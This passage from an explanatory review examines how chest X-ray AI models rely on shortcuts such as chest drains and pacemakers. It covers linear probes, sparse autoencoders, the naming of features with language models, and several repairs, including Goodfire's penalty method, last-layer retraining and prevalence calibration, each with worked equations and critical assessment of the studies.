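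A hospital can instead use the model's confidence to decide who should read an image. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested this for ARDS. Physicians were more accurate than the model on images where it had low confidence, and the model was often more accurate where physicians were unsure. The best strategy was to have the model read each radiograph first and pass those with low-confidence results to physicians, which worked better than using the model or physicians alone.

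Confident mistakes would still get through, as they did with the error-predicting program that Chen and colleagues tested. The biased pneumonia model in the trial would have kept its predictions for patients aged 80 or over, because it gave all of them high scores.

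## Finding shortcuts inside a model and removing them

A heat map can show that a network used the area over the heart, but not whether it responded to the heart's size or to a pacemaker. To find out what a network has detected, researchers study its activations, the numbers it calculates between the image and the final score.

### Reading one concept with a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read one concept, such as "chest drain", from a network's activations. Researchers run labeled images through the network and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, a. They then train the probe to predict the label from that list:

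p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · a + b)))

Here w · a is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Training changes only w and b, and the network stays fixed. If the probe works on new images, the layer contains information correlated with drains.

A probe is named after the label people gave the images, but it may detect something else. If nearly all the patients with drains had bedside X-rays and the others did not, a "chest drain" probe could be detecting whether the X-ray was taken at the bedside.

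A successful probe also doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, because a network can encode a drain without using it to calculate the pneumothorax score. To test this, researchers can move the activations, a, a short distance along the concept's direction, v, and measure how much the disease score changes. If the score is u · a plus a constant, it changes by u · v for each unit of movement.

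The probe's weights may be the wrong choice for v. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is the image's brightness, plus 1 if there is a drain, and the second is brightness alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the brightness, so its weights are (1, −1). But adding a drain changes only the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0). If the disease score is the sum of the two activations, adding a drain raises it by 1. Moving along the probe's direction leaves the score unchanged, which wrongly suggests that the network ignores drains.

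Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) warn about this kind of distortion in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. A common alternative to a probe's direction is the difference of means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, using bird photographs whose backgrounds always matched the type of bird during training. When they penalized reliance on the background, worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference of means and 80% with a probe's direction.

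Pahde and colleagues also checked whether networks trained to detect enlarged hearts had encoded pacemakers, which are more common in CheXpert patients with an enlarged heart. They scored each image by how far its activations lay along the pacemaker direction, and the highest-scoring images included some with unlabeled pacemakers. This worked in layers near the output but not in earlier ones. The result shows that the networks encoded pacemakers, but not how much they relied on them. The scores also offer a quick way to find images for a direct test.

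Pedersen and colleagues also used probes to see how deep in MedCLIP the answer emerged. They trained 17 probes to predict pneumothorax, one after each of the image network's 16 blocks and one at its final output. At each depth they measured confidence, the distance between the probe's score and 0.5. Confidence stayed low until block 13, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax. For patients without one, it stayed below 0.25 but was higher in those with drains than in those without.

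The researchers consider this pattern consistent with a drain shortcut. In an earlier study with artificial shortcuts, small objects such as a red square raised confidence in later layers, and noise across the whole image raised it in earlier ones. But the edge of a collapsed lung is also a small feature, and confidence rose late in patients without drains too. The measure also ignores which answer the probe favors, since scores of 0.3 and 0.7 count as equal confidence. The AUROC gap between patients with and without drains is only 0.03, and the drain labels are unreliable, so the probes provide only weak evidence that MedCLIP relies on drains.

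### Testing thousands of concepts

An ordinary probe can only find a cue that someone has thought of. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of thousands of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English plus specialist terms. A CLIP model scores how well each word matches each image, and these scores replace human labels. For each word, the method finds a direction in the activations of the model under study and calculates how much that model's answer changes along it.

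The method was tested on artificial images of shapes, which made it possible to control which features predicted the label. In one experiment, a feature was negatively correlated with the label in the training images but positively correlated with it in the test images. The method, which uses the model's activations, identified the feature's true effect on the model 92% of the time. A comparison method that did not use the activations did so only 18% of the time, because the new correlation in the test images skewed its results. The method failed on concepts of position, such as left and right, which heat maps handle well.

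When Janizek and colleagues applied the method to CheXpert, "wiring" was one of the top concepts for the answer "abnormal". This fits other studies that link heart-monitor wires to disease. But a CLIP model chose which images matched the word, so the concept could also include drains or other thin lines. A ranking like this can help researchers choose what to test next, such as whether removing the wires from an image changes the answer.

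### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts. It addresses a problem with individual activations, which often respond to several unrelated things. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The input x is the list of activations from the network under study. The encoder turns it into a longer list of features, h, where σ usually replaces negative values with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂. The first term of the penalty L measures the rebuilding error. The second adds up the sizes of the features, so training keeps most of them at zero for any one image. Each column of W₂ holds the pattern of activations that one feature represents.

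Suppose the activations are (3, 4), and three features stand for the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first two features at sizes 3 and 4, which makes the second term 7λ, or the third alone at size 5, which makes it 5λ. Both options rebuild the activations perfectly, so the autoencoder will use the third feature. If drains usually produce activations in those proportions, the third feature comes to detect drains. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest features.

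Training doesn't name the features. To name one, researchers collect the images that activate it most strongly and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. These images often share several things, which can lead to the wrong name. If the top ten all show a pneumothorax, a drain and a bedside projection, researchers can't tell from them which of the three the feature detects. Testing the feature on images with a drain but no pneumothorax would help separate those two. The name may also not fit the many images that activate the feature weakly, because they may differ from the top ones.

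### Checking the names

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) checked such names on a large scale in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on a middle layer of the report-writing model MAIRA-2. GPT-4o proposed a name for almost every feature, based on 50 examples. A language model then predicted from the name alone whether the feature would be active in each of 200 new examples.

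Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which the researchers give as the level for random guessing. One of the highest-scoring features, at 0.96, was named for descriptions of placing or removing a chest tube. But GPT-4o received only text, because the researchers doubted its ability to read radiographs, and MAIRA-2's input also contained text. So the feature might respond to the words "chest tube" rather than to a tube in the image.

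They also tested whether changing a feature had the effect its name implied. They added the feature's pattern to MAIRA-2's activations and compared the new report with the original. Across the features tested, at most 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended way, and about 35% did not change at all. Strengthening a feature named for telephoning urgent findings to a doctor added a pneumothorax to one report, so either the name was wrong or the feature was mixed up with others.

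*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) studied image encoders on CT and MRI images instead of chest radiographs. It included an encoder with random weights as a control. The autoencoders explained up to 91.5% of the variation in the random encoder's activations, compared with 94.1% for a trained medical encoder. But when the autoencoder features were used to identify anatomy, the AUROC was at most 0.65 for the random encoder and reached about 0.82 for the trained one. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations accurately even when its features mean very little.

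Wesp and colleagues had the model MedGemma name the 100 most consistent features of each trained encoder, then had a separate run of MedGemma pick each feature's name from five options. It picked correctly for 70 features of the medical encoder and 83 of a general-purpose one. No human experts checked the names, and the dataset excluded cases with disease, so these results don't show that the same process could name a disease or an artifact correctly.

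### CXR-LanIC and the radiologist's report

Tang and colleagues propose CXR-LanIC, a method for exposing hidden failures. It uses a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that predicts one set of numbers from a different set. The transcoder's input is 1,024 numbers, half describing the radiograph and half describing the radiologist's report on it. The transcoder calculates 15,000 features, keeps the 32 strongest and uses them to predict an image classifier's internal activations.

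Tang and colleagues trained 100 transcoders, which gave them 1.5 million features. They kept those that were active in 0.1% to 50% of the training images, had similar images and reports among their ten strongest examples, and seemed clinically relevant. This left about 5,000 patterns:

| Category | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Lungs | 1,500 |
| Anatomical structures | 1,200 |
| Heart | 800 |
| Space around the lungs | 600 |
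| Artifacts | 500 |
| Devices | 400 |

Many of these patterns may be near-duplicates, because each transcoder trained on a random 95% of the same data. A simple linear model then predicts each of five findings from 20 to 50 patterns. A doctor could in principle see which patterns raised the score for edema, and by how much.

Giving the transcoders the radiologist's report is a serious problem. The classifier receives only the image, so the report can't be part of the reason for its answer. Suppose the classifier predicts edema because it has detected a pacemaker, and the report also mentions edema. The transcoders can use the word "edema" to help predict the classifier's activations. The explanation might then attribute the prediction to a pattern for edema and hide the pacemaker shortcut. A new radiograph also has no report yet, and Tang and colleagues don't explain what the transcoders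 should receive instead.

The 5,000 patterns from the experiments also have no names yet, although the paper's method section describes 500 to 1,000 named patterns that passed a check by a language model. Tang and colleagues planned to have Claude Sonnet 4.5 name the patterns, using the images and excerpts from the reports, before the radiologists' review. The accuracy of 0.88 is for the underlying classifier, and Tang and colleagues give no score for the model built from the patterns.

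### Goodfire's attempt to remove the drain shortcut

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used a sparse autoencoder to find and remove a shortcut. They took 1,152 radiographs from CheXpert, one per patient. Half showed a pneumothorax and a drain, and the other half showed neither, so a network could get every training case right by detecting drains. They left an existing image encoder, RAD-DINO, unchanged and trained only a final layer, which turns 768 numbers from the encoder into a pneumothorax score.

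They trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's output and selected the 120 features that best separated patients with and without a pneumothorax. For each feature, Claude Opus 5.5 received the five training radiographs on which it was strongest, with the active areas highlighted, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be a spurious cue.

They gave Claude two sets of instructions, with no drain labels in either case. One explained the drain problem and asked about tubes, which led to 24 features. The other didn't mention drains but listed medical devices, text markers and image borders as possible spurious cues. This led to 38 features, including some for drains, heart-monitor wires, side markers and the edges of the image.

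Fel and colleagues then turned the chosen features into a direction. They scored 600 radiographs by how active the features were and compared the highest-scoring 40% with the lowest-scoring 40%, separately among patients with and without a pneumothorax. The difference of means gave a direction v that represented the suspected shortcut. They could add more directions to cover variations, such as drains on different sides of the chest.

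Finally, they trained the last layer with an extra penalty for using v. In its simplest form, the total is

L = ordinary penalty + λ(u · v)²

where u is the last layer's list of weights. Suppose the encoder outputs one number for drains and another for the lung edge, and v is (1, 0). Weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) might fit the training labels equally well, because drains and collapsed lungs always occur together. But the first option costs an extra 4λ and the second costs nothing extra, so training now favors the lung edge.

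The test set had 25 patients for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the same layer was trained on balanced data. With the features Claude chose, several versions of the penalty reached at least 56.0%. Both sets of instructions worked, and several directions worked better than one.

With only 25 patients in a group, 56% accuracy means 14 correct, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 73%. A repair that beat balanced training by a few percentage points would get one or two more patients right. A coin toss would be right half the time, so even the balanced model detected pneumothorax poorly in its worst group. The experiment shows that the penalty can reduce reliance on drains, but it doesn't show that the resulting model is good enough for a hospital to use.

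The repair also depended on drain labels, even though Claude never saw them. Fel and colleagues used the labels to choose the 600 radiographs, so that a quarter showed a drain without a pneumothorax and a quarter showed a pneumothorax without a drain. They also tuned the penalty on 100 validation patients whose drain status was known. A hospital with 600 such images could simply have trained the last layer on them. The perfect link between drains and pneumothorax was artificial. Real data contain exceptions, and a model can learn something from them during ordinary training.

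Leaving the encoder unchanged also made the task easier. In the bird experiments, when Fel and colleagues let the whole network train, it could start encoding the background in a new direction that the penalty didn't cover. Recalculating the direction during training helped, but a probe trained before a repair may no longer detect the shortcut afterward, even if the network still uses it. The repaired network therefore needs to be tested on images where the shortcut appears without the disease, such as X-rays of healthy patients with drains.

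### Repairs without looking inside

Three other repairs don't require anyone to interpret a network's activations, but they all require drain labels as well as pneumothorax labels:

| Repair | What it changes | Where it needs drain labels |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training | The whole network | Training images |
| Retraining the last layer | The last layer | A small balanced set |
| Prevalence calibration | The final score | Validation images and every new patient |

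In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician suspected that a pneumothorax model could rely on drains as a shortcut. The clinician asked a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, for a model that did not. The training images from ChestX-ray14 had no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a drain detector on a small public dataset. It then used the detector's labels to balance the training images across the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax.

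The partial correlation between drains and the model's predictions fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms on images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no influence. Among patients without drains, the AUROC improved in all five test cohorts, for example from 0.82 to 0.86 on a US dataset and from 0.70 to 0.90 at a hospital in Nagoya, Japan. This last improvement is the most useful result of the three repairs, because it shows that the model detects untreated pneumothoraces better.

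Balancing may not explain all of the improvement. The agent also trained the network to make drains harder to detect from its activations, and it used two general methods for preventing overconfidence. The final model still found only 68% of pneumothoraces without drains, at a specificity of 85%. The agent's user guide states that the threshold favors specificity because missing a pneumothorax is worse than a false alarm, but that would be a reason to favor sensitivity.

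Retraining only the last layer takes less computation. Researchers train a network as usual, freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on a small set of X-rays in which drains do not predict the disease. The repair for heart-failure networks also froze the earlier layers, but it retrained the last one on the skewed data.

Prevalence calibration, from Kina and Petersen, changes only the score. An ordinary network's scores reflect how common pneumothorax was in training among patients with drains (75%) and without them (25%). To remove the difference, the method converts a score r from the rate in the patient's group, π, to a common rate, π*:

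f(r) = (π*/π)r / [(π*/π)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r)]

With π* set to 0.5, this divides the odds by 3 for patients with drains and multiplies them by 3 for everyone else. Suppose a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax scores 0.6, and a patient with an untreated pneumothorax scores 0.4. The adjustment changes their scores to 0.33 and 0.67, so the untreated patient now ranks higher. In the experiments, Kina and Petersen fitted the adjustment to validation images from each group, because a network's scores may not match the true rates exactly.

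They compared this with retraining the last layer. The first AUROC in each cell is for images where drain and pneumothorax go together, and the second is for images where only one is present:

| Model | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Prevalence calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 / 0.23 | 0.81 / 0.45 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.89 / 0.57 | 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.87 |
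| MedImageInsight | 0.90 / 0.64 | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.89 |

With calibration, all three models did much better on the second group of images. The drop on the first group is expected, because the models can no longer infer the answer from the drain. The two general medical models now have a higher AUROC on the second group than on the first, so the adjustment may have overcorrected and begun to favor patients without drains. These figures are also imprecise because there were only 100 test images.

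Calibration can't change how the model ranks patients without drains against one another, because it adjusts all their predictions by the same rule. The scores above don't show this limit. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, calibration has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Detecting untreated cases better requires improving the network itself, as Zhao and colleagues did.

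### What this has added, and the cases nobody has tried

Researchers already knew about the drain shortcut from a radiologist's review of a network's errors. Goodfire came closest to finding it independently with its second set of instructions, which also pointed to wires, markers and image edges. But Fel and colleagues did not test how much each of these affected the pneumothorax score. So far, looking inside chest X-ray models has mainly produced lists of possible shortcuts and new ways to reduce reliance on a known one. None of these studies used this approach to find a harmful failure that ordinary testing had missed.

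None of them tested skin folds, false infiltrates caused by a patient's position, or the cause of edema. Tang and colleagues' two examples therefore remain untested, even with the kind of method they recommend.

A probe could test whether an edema network already encodes the cause of the edema. Researchers could collect radiographs of patients whose doctors had determined the cause from the edema fluid, then train a probe to predict it from the network's activations. If the probe did well, the network would already encode useful information about the cause, and training on better labels might be enough to make the network use it. If the probe did badly, the network might have discarded the information, or the radiographs might never have contained it. Comparing the probe with radiologists on the same images would help distinguish these two explanations.

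Confusion between skin folds and lung edges would be harder to find by naming features. Goodfire's instructions told Claude to treat the edge of the lung as evidence of a pneumothorax. If a feature responded to both lung edges and skin folds, its five strongest examples could easily all be real lung edges, and Claude would have no reason to flag it. Someone would have to add radiographs with known skin folds to expose the problem.
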